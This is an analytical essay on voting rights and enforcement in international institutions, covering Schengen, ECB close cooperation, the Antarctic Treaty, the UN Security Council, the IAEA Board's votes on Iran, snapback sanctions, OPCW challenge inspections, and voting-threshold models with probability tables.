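Swiss voters have decided three times on measures whose rejection could have ended Switzerland's Schengen agreement. They approved biometric passports in 2009 with 50.1 per cent of the vote, stricter gun rules in 2019 with 64 per cent, and more money for the EU border agency Frontex in 2022 with 71 per cent. The 2009 margin was about 5,500 votes, so fear of losing Schengen may have decided the result. The other two majorities were larger, and many of those voters may have supported the measures for their own sake. Nobody knows whether the EU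 would have let the agreement lapse, because no associated state has definitively refused a measure.

The gun rules also show that a state without a vote can change a text. Switzerland lets soldiers keep their service rifles when they leave the army. During the drafting, it obtained an exception for countries that have conscription and have had such a tradition for at least 50 years. The exception applied to almost no other country, so other governments gave up little by agreeing to it.

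The associated states and the EU have no joint court. The Mixed Committee monitors how courts interpret the rules, and the agreement can also end if a lasting difference in interpretation arises that the committee cannot resolve. A state can leave by giving six months' notice.

### Bank supervision: a vote on the draft but not on the decision

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. An EU state outside the euro can join this system through "close cooperation" under Article 7 of Regulation 1024/2013. The ECB has no direct power over banks in such a state, so it instructs the national supervisor, and national law must require the supervisor to obey.

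The arrangement deals mainly with enforcement decisions, such as telling a bank to hold more capital, so it is more relevant to restricted voting on enforcement than the EEA, where some states cannot vote on new rules.

The Supervisory Board prepares a complete draft of each decision, and the non-euro state has a seat and a full vote there. The draft then goes to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's executive board and the heads of the euro states' central banks. The non-euro state has no seat on the Council, because the EU's treaties limit membership to the euro area. The draft becomes final unless the Council objects, normally within ten working days.

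This order gives the non-euro state more influence than its legal position suggests. Supervisors do the detailed work on the Supervisory Board, where the state votes, and their decisions take effect unless the other body objects. The state has only one of more than twenty votes on the Board, however, so it can easily be outvoted there.

The safeguards depend on which body the state disagrees with:

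- If the state opposes the Supervisory Board's draft, it can send its reasons to the Governing Council within five working days. The Governing Council must decide within another five and explain its answer in writing. If it still adopts the decision, the state can end close cooperation immediately and is not bound by that decision.
- If the Governing Council objects to a draft that the state supports, the state can ask it to reconsider, and it must answer within 30 days. If it maintains its objection, the state can declare that a revised decision will not bind it. The ECB then considers whether to suspend or end the cooperation.

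A state can also leave without a dispute after three years, but must then wait three years to return. The ECB can end the cooperation if the state stops following instructions. Banks can ask an administrative review board to examine a decision that directly concerns them, and can go to the Court of Justice.

Only Bulgaria and Croatia have used close cooperation, both from October 2020. Bulgaria applied in July 2018. The ECB first examined six Bulgarian banks and found that two had a combined capital shortfall of about €315 million. Croatia applied in May 2019, and the ECB found no shortfall at the five Croatian banks it examined. Both countries joined as part of preparing to adopt the euro. Croatia gained its seat on the Governing Council in January 2023, 27 months after its close cooperation began, and Bulgaria gained its seat in January 2026, after 63 months.

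Neither country appears to have used its right to leave over a disputed decision. Leaving would have put their entry to the euro at risk, so the right was of little use to them. It would have been more useful to Sweden or Denmark, which had no plan to adopt the euro, but both considered close cooperation and stayed out. Since the right to leave did not attract them, the arrangement has so far served only states on their way to a full vote.

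### Antarctica: votes earned by research

The 12 states that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 have a permanent right to take part in decisions. Under Article IX, a state that joins later has this right only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as by building a station or sending an expedition. States with decision rights are called consultative parties.

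At the start of 2025, the Antarctic Treaty had 58 parties, of which 29, the consultative parties, had decision rights. These are the 12 original signatories and 17 states that qualified later through their research in Antarctica, most recently Czechia in 2014. A state can qualify without a permanent base, as the Netherlands did in 1990 while relying on other countries' stations. None of the 17 has lost its status, although the treaty's wording would allow this if a state stopped its research.

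The existing consultative parties decide by consensus whether an applicant has done enough scientific research, so each has a veto. Canada and Belarus have applied, and the meetings in 2023 and 2024 ended without agreement on either. By most accounts, Russia and China resisted Canada's application, while Ukraine and its supporters resisted Belarus's because of its part in Russia's war. Canada has a long record of polar research, so its case suggests that governments assessing an applicant's scientific effort can end up judging its political alignment instead.

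Antarctic Treaty states without decision rights have attended the treaty's meetings since 1983 and may speak. A measure adopted at a meeting takes effect once all the consultative parties (the states with decision rights) entitled to attend have approved it, but it does not automatically bind the others. The 1991 environmental protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. When the consultative parties amend its annexes, the amendment normally applies to another state only after that state approves it.

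The rules on protected areas come closer to binding states that have no vote. A state that accepts the relevant annex promises to keep its people out of these areas unless they have a permit, and the consultative parties then choose the areas. Inspection rights are also unequal, since under Article VII only consultative parties may appoint inspectors, but every party must open its stations to them at any time. Poorer states may find it hard to object, since they have few stations and inspections are rare.

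The treaty also has a clause like the Schengen one. If the consultative parties unanimously amend the treaty itself, any other party that fails to ratify the change within two years of its entry into force is treated as having withdrawn. The consultative parties have never used this power. The treaty gives states no general right to leave whenever they choose.

### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | European Economic Area | Schengen association | Close cooperation | Antarctic Treaty |
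|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice before the decision | Experts advise on drafts | Officials and ministers discuss drafts | Seat and vote on drafts | May attend and speak |
| Right to refuse | Yes; related rules may be suspended | Yes; the whole agreement ends unless all agree to save it | Yes, by leaving at once | Most measures need the state's own approval |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice; loss of single market rights | 6 months' notice; border checks could return | After three years, or at once in a dispute | No general exit clause |
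| Independent review | EFTA Surveillance Authority and EFTA Court | No joint court | Review board and Court of Justice | Under the treaty itself, only if the disputing states agree |
| Route to a vote | Join the EU | Join the EU | Adopt the euro | Substantial research, accepted by consensus |

States without a vote seem to gain more from having a say early in the process than from the right to refuse a decision. Switzerland got the gun rules changed before they were adopted, and it kept the agreement. Norway refused the postal directive, which gave it a few years' delay but did not change the directive. These are only two cases, and the Swiss request was easy to grant, but the same reason applies more generally. Once the voting states have agreed on a text, reopening it for an outsider may upset the whole compromise.

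The EU has neither imposed the EEA's narrow penalty nor terminated a state's Schengen membership, although the EEA penalty should be easier to carry out. One possible reason is that Article 102 lets the EU continue talks, while the Schengen deadlines run without a further decision. Such automatic deadlines give a government more reason to comply. The drawback is that a dispute over a minor rule could end an agreement that both sides value.

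Independent review is strongest in the EEA and in bank supervision, where private companies and citizens depend on the rules. Review does not replace a vote, because a court can decide what a rule means and whether Norway has broken it, but cannot release Norway from a rule that Norway considers unwise.

In all four systems, the voting states also decide which other states can vote. Every EU government must agree to a new member, the Council decides who adopts the euro, and each consultative party can block an Antarctic applicant. The Council judges euro candidates against published criteria for inflation, deficits, debt, exchange rates and interest rates, which leaves less room for disputes like the one that has held up Canada's Antarctic application.

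### Why states accepted the bargain

Norway's participation in the European Economic Area (EEA) began as a compromise between governments that wanted access to the EU market and voters who opposed joining the EU. Norwegians rejected membership in referendums in 1972 and 1994, and the Storting approved the EEA by 130 votes to 35 in 1992. The EEA Review Committee described the EEA as almost every party's second choice, which made it easier for supporters and opponents of membership to govern in coalition. Membership would give Norway a vote in the EU, but also duties in areas the EEA does not cover, including fisheries.

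Iceland made a similar choice in August 2026, when its voters rejected further negotiations on joining the EU. According to Euractiv, Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir concluded that most of the country was satisfied with its current position. A state can therefore prefer to remain without a vote even when it could realistically get one.

Seven EFTA countries negotiated the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, but only Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein remain in the EEA without belonging to the EU. Swiss voters rejected the agreement, and Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, a year after it took effect. No other state has since joined the EEA without joining the EU. The arrangement has lasted for three small, rich countries whose interests are close to the EU's, which is weak evidence that it would suit large states or rivals.

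Bulgaria and Croatia accepted bank supervision without a final vote because the arrangement was temporary and led to the euro. Most parties to the Antarctic Treaty without decision rights have few obligations, and they can gain those rights later by doing research in Antarctica. Switzerland gets open borders and access to police databases through Schengen, and it can still put each important measure to its own voters.

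The voting states must also find the arrangement worthwhile, and the EU is now less sure that it is. Norway has been negotiating since 2025 to join the EU's system for health emergencies, and would prefer to take its own decisions in parallel, as it does in the EEA. Von Lingen told members of the European Parliament in October 2026 that the backlog had reached 677 acts, and asked whether the same model would work for health or a more effective one was needed, according to Energi og Klima's *EUs tydelige beskjed*. The main issues in the negotiations are whether Norway must hand decision-making power to the EU and how much it must pay to take part.

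## Small councils that decide for a large membership

Only 15 governments vote on United Nations Security Council sanctions, but all 193 UN members must comply with them. By contrast, Norway can refuse a new EU law, and most Antarctic measures bind a state only once it has approved them. Like the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) leave most enforcement decisions to a small council of states that acts for the whole membership. Neither agency can order sanctions that bind every UN member, so their hardest cases tend to go to the Security Council.

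### The Security Council: nine votes and no veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member votes, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and none of them can serve two terms in a row. More than 50 UN members have never had a seat.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any nine votes are enough for a procedural decision, such as adopting an agenda. Every other decision also needs "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a resolution fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. Despite the word "concurring", an abstention does not count as a veto. In January 2020 a resolution on aid to Syria passed although France was the only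 permanent member to vote for it. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on Council procedure, considers whether the resolution would have passed if France had abstained too. Past practice and a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice both suggest that it would have.

Seven elected members can also block a resolution by withholding support, since only eight votes would remain. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto, and the other founding states insisted on a threshold above a simple majority.

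Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all members to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Article 103 this duty overrides their other treaties. The Council often only recommends or urges action, which creates no duty. When it finds a threat to peace under Chapter VII, however, it can order every member to stop trading with a state or to freeze its assets. That state can ask to speak, but it can vote only if it has a seat on the Council.

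### A recusal rule that members rarely follow

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes. According to *In Hindsight* (2014), a briefing from the independent research group Security Council Report, the rule applies when the decision is not procedural, there is a dispute to which a Council member is a party, and the decision concerns peaceful settlement under Chapter VI or Article 52(3). The rule covers permanent and elected members alike, but not decisions under Chapter VII. A permanent member may therefore have to abstain when the Council recommends negotiations, but it can veto sanctions against itself.

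Members have mostly ignored even this limited duty. The most recent example of compliance in Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) is from 1960, when Argentina abstained on a complaint about Israel's capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* describes the duty as "obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice" and reports that mostly smaller states, such as Liechtenstein and New Zealand, have been willing to protest.

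On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII from the draft, which made it easier to argue that Russia, as a party to the dispute, had a duty to abstain. Norway told the Council that Russia should have abstained. Russia also held the Council's rotating presidency that month.

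Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, proposes a reading of Article 27(3) that would bring the rule back into use. The rule is difficult to apply because someone must decide whether a dispute exists and who is a party to it. No court decides this before a vote, and a permanent member can claim that the decision is substantive and veto it.

Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has met within ten working days of each Security Council veto to debate it. The Assembly can embarrass the government that cast the veto but cannot overturn the result.

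### How the IAEA fills its Board

The IAEA has about 180 members, and its 35-member Board of Governors chooses some of the next Board's members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member from each region that the ten do not cover. It usually designates 13 members this way, always including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

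The agency's full conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa get four each, Eastern Europe gets three, the Middle East and South Asia share two, and South East Asia and the Far East get one each. The remaining two rotate among African and Asian regions.

The technology test leaves some room for politics. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid.

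Most Board decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its inspection agreement, need only more votes for than against, with abstentions not counted. A member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote, which probably explains why one of the 35 members could not vote on Iran in September 2026. The 24 Chasa article *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН* attributes the missing vote to unpaid dues.

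Inspectors report a suspected breach to the agency's director general, who passes the case to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any breach. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, the Board must also report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but it has treated finding non-compliance and reporting it as separate decisions, sometimes made more than a year apart. The agency's own penalties, such as ending technical assistance or suspending a member's rights, are mild.

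### Twenty years of votes on Iran

| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Demand information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

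In February 2006 only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against the decision by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China supported it, having agreed on a common position with the Security Council's Western permanent members a few days earlier. Iran responded by ending the wider inspections it had been allowing voluntarily and by resuming uranium enrichment.

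The Security Council then demanded that Iran stop enriching. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them in three further resolutions up to 2010. Iran went on enriching until it accepted limits in negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. By then the United States and the EU had added much harsher sanctions of their own on oil and banking, so the UN measures only partly explain why Iran agreed.

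The June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at several undeclared sites, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it, and two members did not vote. The Board adopted it on 12 June, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* confirms. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

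Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, later suggested that the agency was giving political cover to the attackers. The Board has no power to authorise force, and one day is far too short to plan an operation of that size. But Araghchi's complaint points to a risk for any state concerned, since the Board cannot control how other governments use its findings.

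For another year, Western governments discussed reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Board's June 2026 resolution still did not do so, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called action by the Security Council unlikely, because Russia and China could veto it and had already said the report had no legal basis.

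The September 2026 report had only four fewer supporters than the one in 2006. More importantly, Russia and China had switched sides, which did not matter at the Board but could be decisive at the Security Council.

The low threshold also helped. If the Board had needed two thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 decision would have passed, and the September 2026 report would have failed by one vote. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of its members voted to report it. The Security Council took no action against Syria over the reactor.

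### Snapback: sanctions return unless the Council stops them

When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal in Resolution 2231 of July 2015, it lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran broke the deal. The resolution therefore included a procedure known as snapback, which JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* describes as intended to put the sanctions beyond any veto. It works as follows:

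1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions apply again.

Continuing sanctions relief for Iran requires a Security Council resolution with nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member friendly to Iran can veto new sanctions, but it cannot use its veto to stop the old ones returning, because the only resolution to veto is the one continuing the relief. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can restore them by vetoing that resolution. This gives a single government much more power than the EU's reverse majority, under which one government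 cannot keep a fine in place alone.

Only participants can start the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, still participants, gave notice on 28 August 2025. South Korea, then president of the Council, introduced the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September the draft received 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions (UN, *10,001st Meeting*). It had too little support to pass even without the three permanent members' votes against it.

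China and Russia then proposed extending the relief until 18 April 2026 to give diplomacy more time. According to the UN's *10006th Meeting (PM)*, the proposal failed on 26 September by the same count. Only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them. The governments that had started the procedure held that the six earlier Security Council resolutions were back in force two days later.

### The dispute over whether snapback worked

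China, Russia and Iran say that the three European governments had no right to use snapback and skipped steps that the deal required. They argue, among other things, that the Europeans had failed to lift their own sanctions on time and could not rely on a deal they were breaking. They add that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's whole mandate on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the Europeans reply that the procedure had finished before that date, so only the provisions suspending the sanctions expired.

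The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. The notifying state need only say that it "believes" there has been a breach, so it does not have to prove one before the 30 days begin. The argument about the Europeans' own conduct is more serious, because states sometimes lose a right under an agreement by breaking it. No court has ruled on the matter, and the resolution does not provide for one to do so, so each government acts on its own interpretation.

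Russia and China have used the disagreement to obstruct the sanctions. The Council's sanctions committee on Iran works by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. By June 2026 the two had blocked an update to the sanctions list, eight nominations to the panel of experts that investigates violations, and the committee's reports. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none, but each time China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee.

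In 2026, the Council repeatedly voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, on matters concerning the sanctions. The majority prevailed in March, and again in June according to the UN's *10168th Meeting (PM)*, because the votes were on whether to hold a meeting, a procedural question that no member can veto. On 17 September, a United States proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate received the same vote but failed, because it was a substantive decision and Russia and China vetoed it, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. The committee survived because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

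Snapback therefore kept a veto from stopping the sanctions' return, but permanent members could still block the monitoring of compliance. When a panel's mandate expires, any of the five can veto its renewal. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, responded by promising an independent panel of willing states, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Eleven governments set up a similar group for North Korea in 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel. Such a group can publish evidence, but the Charter does not oblige other states to cooperate with it.

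The Security Council met on Iran again on 27 October, after another agenda vote of 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Council that the agency still could not verify Iran's declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). In Iran, inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station. In its report of 13 November, the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

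Iran says it cannot provide safe access to bombed buildings and will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The safety argument has some force at the damaged sites, but Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors also lacked access to undamaged ones.

### Chemical weapons: an inspection that is hard to stop

All 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). At a conference of all members, they elect a 41-member Executive Council for two-year terms. Western states get ten seats, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Regions are expected to give 16 of the 41 seats to states with large chemical industries, but no state is entitled to a permanent seat.

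A substantive decision needs two thirds of all the Council's members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any party can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It must do so within 12 hours, by a vote of three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accusing state nor the state to be inspected may take part in that decision.

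If the requesting and inspected states both have seats on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can keep the inspection going by abstaining. So a state trying to stop an inspection must persuade 31 members overnight.

The state concerned still has some protection. It can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to show compliance in some other way. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on site unless the state agrees to more. They report facts to the Council, which decides whether there was a breach. Condemning a state is harder than collecting evidence under the convention, because the Council's decision needs the usual 28 votes.

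No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the OPCW to test samples from England and did not request an inspection in Russia. An accuser has to name a place to inspect, which can reveal what its intelligence services know, and if inspectors found nothing there, the accused state's position would be stronger. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own.

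It is uncertain whether the strongest states would admit the inspectors. The 1998 American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The procedure may still have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to measure this because no one has used it.

### Suspending Syria

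Syria joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW has said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW attributed several chemical attacks to the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto, voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify who was responsible. These investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017.

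That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them. The vote was 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, and the decision would have failed with two fewer votes in favour. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold any office in the organisation. The conference needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, so 68 in favour would have been enough. Two thirds of all 193 parties would have been 129.

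Syria was the first member to receive this penalty, but the suspension did not make President Bashar al-Assad's government comply. Inspectors began to make progress only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, with 67 states sponsoring the decision, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. Zimbabwe seems to have come under just as little pressure when it lost its vote at the IMF.

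### Which states the councils can judge

| | Security Council | IAEA Board | OPCW Executive Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 15 of 193 members | 35 of about 180 | 41 of 193 |
| Seats that seldom or never change hands | 5 permanent seats | About 13, for advanced nuclear states | None by right, but large chemical industries have an advantage |
| Votes to find a breach | 9, with no permanent member against | More for than against | 28 |
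| Can the state concerned vote if it has a seat? | Yes, apart from the narrow duty to abstain | Yes | Yes, but not on stopping a challenge inspection |
| Who acts on a finding | Governments | Security Council, then governments | The conference or, in grave cases, the Security Council |

The Security Council cannot impose sanctions on a permanent member unless that member chooses not to veto them. The same five states have a different kind of protection at the IAEA Board. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. They could hardly commit the breach the Board accused Iran of, because they do not have the same duty.

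The chemical weapons ban applies to all its members, including the strongest. Russia and the United States both declared huge stockpiles and destroyed them under OPCW inspection, Russia by 2017 and the United States by 2023. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012. In December 2011 the conference of member states had decided, with only Iran voting against, to let them continue if they reported more often and accepted extra visits. This was lenient, but a penalty would not have sped up the destruction. Strong states can also lose their seats on the Executive Council, as Russia did in November 2023, when it lost a re-election vote for the first time.

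Rotation makes a council's voting record harder to interpret. At the IAEA, votes for resolutions on Iran rose from 19 in June 2025 to 23 in September 2026, but some of the Board's elected members had changed in between, so the increase does not show that four governments changed their minds. Rotation also makes it harder for a state under suspicion to rely on the same supporters from year to year. At the Security Council, however, a state can still rely on a supporter that is a permanent member. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons, although nine of the 15 members voted for them.

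## How the choice of voters changes what is enforced and who joins

The IAEA's Board can find a state in breach more easily than the OPCW's council can, because the Board's voting threshold is lower. Economists describe the choice between low and high thresholds as a trade-off between two drawbacks.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing in advance how many members of a group must agree before the group can act. If few must agree, the group will often act against that person's interests. The expected harm falls as the required number rises, and it reaches zero at unanimity because the person can then veto anything harmful.

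The burden of reaching agreement, by contrast, grows as more members must agree. It grows slowly at first, because the group can replace a member who asks for too much with another. Near unanimity it grows steeply, because the group needs nearly every member's consent and each can hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock include bargains that never happen in this burden. If k members must agree, the best rule is the k that minimizes D(k) + E(k), where D(k) is the burden of deciding and E(k) is the burden of being outvoted.

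Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision can take away property or established rights, so this argument doesn't favour a bare majority. That fits the European Union's rule that a government can lose its voting rights only after a unanimous finding against it.

Posner and Alan Sykes apply the idea to states, and call a state's loss from being outvoted an exploitation cost. According to Forethought's summary, they predict looser rules among similar states, which lose less when outvoted, and among rich states. They also suggest quadratic voting, in which two votes cost a state four times as much as one, and three cost nine times as much, so that states can show how strongly they feel. This would work badly for enforcement unless the state facing enforcement had to recuse itself, because that state usually cares most and would buy the most votes.

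Buchanan and Tullock assume that nobody knows in advance who will be in the deciding group. A council with named members breaks that assumption and adds a third cost, N(k), to the decision cost D(k) and the external cost E(k). N(k) falls on states that have no vote, and it does not reach zero even at unanimity, because only the voting parties have a veto. If the voting parties choose the rule, they have little reason to count N(k), so they will tend to require fewer votes than the whole membership would.

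### Justified and unjustified measures

Suppose a council with n voters considers a justified measure, such as an inspection backed by good evidence of a breach. Each voter supports it with probability p, whatever the others do. Unanimity passes it with probability pⁿ. If m is the smallest number of votes above half, a majority rule passes it with probability

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = m to j = n,

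where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j supporters from n voters.

The table uses p = 0.9 for a justified measure and p = 0.3 for an unjustified one. Both values are assumptions.

| Voters | Justified, unanimity | Justified, majority | Unjustified, unanimity | Unjustified, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| 15 | 20.6% | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 35 | 2.5% | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | 0.6% |

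Unanimity and majority rule are identical when only two members vote. With 35 voters, a unanimity rule blocks 39 of every 40 justified measures, even though each voter is 90 per cent likely to support one. Under majority rule, a larger council is better at both approving justified measures and rejecting unjustified ones, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

A larger council is more likely to decide correctly only if most of its voters are more likely to be right than wrong. If a government is unpopular and each voter backs an unjustified measure against it with probability 0.6, a council of 15 voting by majority passes the measure 79 per cent of the time, and a council of 35 passes it 89 per cent of the time.

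Thresholds between a majority and unanimity can do better than either. A council of 15 that requires ten votes passes 99.8 per cent of justified measures and 0.4 per cent of unjustified ones. Ten is the best threshold when justified and unjustified measures are proposed equally often and blocking a justified one does as much harm as passing an unjustified one. But suppose the voters count the harm from an unjustified measure at a hundredth of its true size, because it always falls on a state outside the council. Ignoring N(k) in this way lowers their best threshold to nine and makes an unjustified measure about four times as likely to pass.

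These figures cover what a council adopts, but states do not always carry out what it adopts. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* finds that when nobody can force states to comply, unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of conditions, because a state that could have vetoed a measure has less reason to disobey it. In the example with 15 voters, majority rule produces more enforcement than unanimity as long as states carry out at least 21 per cent of what the majority adopts. Majority rule does worse if one defector can ruin the measure. For instance, a ban on selling chips to a state may fail because a single outvoted supplier keeps selling.

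### When the state concerned has a seat

If one of the 15 voters is the state concerned, and it always votes against measures aimed at itself, no such measure can pass under unanimity. Under a majority rule, eight of the other 14 must agree, and they almost always do if the measure is justified.

| Rule in a council of 15 | Justified measure takes effect | Unjustified measure takes effect |
|---|---|---|
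| Unanimity, state concerned votes | 0% | 0% |
| Unanimity with recusal | 22.9% | under 0.001% |
| Two thirds with recusal (10 of 14 in favour) | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Majority, with or without recusal (8 in favour) | 99.98% | 3.1% |
| Reverse majority with recusal (8 of 14 against to reject) | over 99.99% | 9.3% |
| Reverse two thirds with recusal (10 of 14 against to reject) | over 99.99% | 41.6% |

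Recusal makes a large difference under unanimity, because the state concerned can no longer veto a measure against itself, but none under a simple majority, because a measure needs eight votes whether 14 or 15 members vote. Recusal likewise makes no difference under a simple majority in any other council with an odd number of members. It also does not stop an ally from voting to protect the state concerned. If one of the remaining 14 members always does so, nothing passes under unanimity, but a justified measure still passes 99.9 per cent of the time under a majority rule.

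A reverse majority is much riskier when rejection takes two thirds of the votes. In this example, which assumes that everyone votes, most of the 14 voters oppose an unjustified measure, but in about 40% of cases fewer than the required ten do, so the measure stands. The snapback procedure for sanctions on Iran made rejection even harder, since one permanent member could block it.

How much the voting rule matters depends on who makes the proposals. If one proposal in ten is unjustified, about 4 per cent of the measures that take effect under the reverse two-thirds rule will be unjustified, compared with 0.02 per cent under the ordinary two-thirds rule. The first figure is tolerable for most purposes if the proposer is cautious, like the European Commission, but not if it acts on every complaint.

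### Voting in blocs

Governments often vote with allies or neighbours rather than independently. Forethought identifies UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body founded in 1964, as the first organisation to build political blocs into its formal rules. Those blocs settled matters with each other by informal consensus.

If the 15 voters form three blocs of five, each voting as one, the council behaves as if it had three members. A majority rule then passes 97.2 per cent of justified measures, slightly fewer than without blocs, but it also passes 21.6 per cent of unjustified ones, up from 5.0 per cent. Unanimity becomes easier to reach, so a unanimity rule passes 72.9 per cent of justified measures instead of 20.6 per cent. If eight of the 15 always vote together, the other seven cannot change the result under majority rule.

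Protective blocs weaken enforcement more than a single ally does. Suppose the state concerned recuses itself but has five loyal allies on the council. The other nine members must then supply all eight votes needed for a majority, and a justified measure passes only 77 per cent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, it could not pass. The calculation for a single ally is therefore a poor guide when regions or alliances protect their own members, and a council's size alone does not show how many independent judgements it contains.

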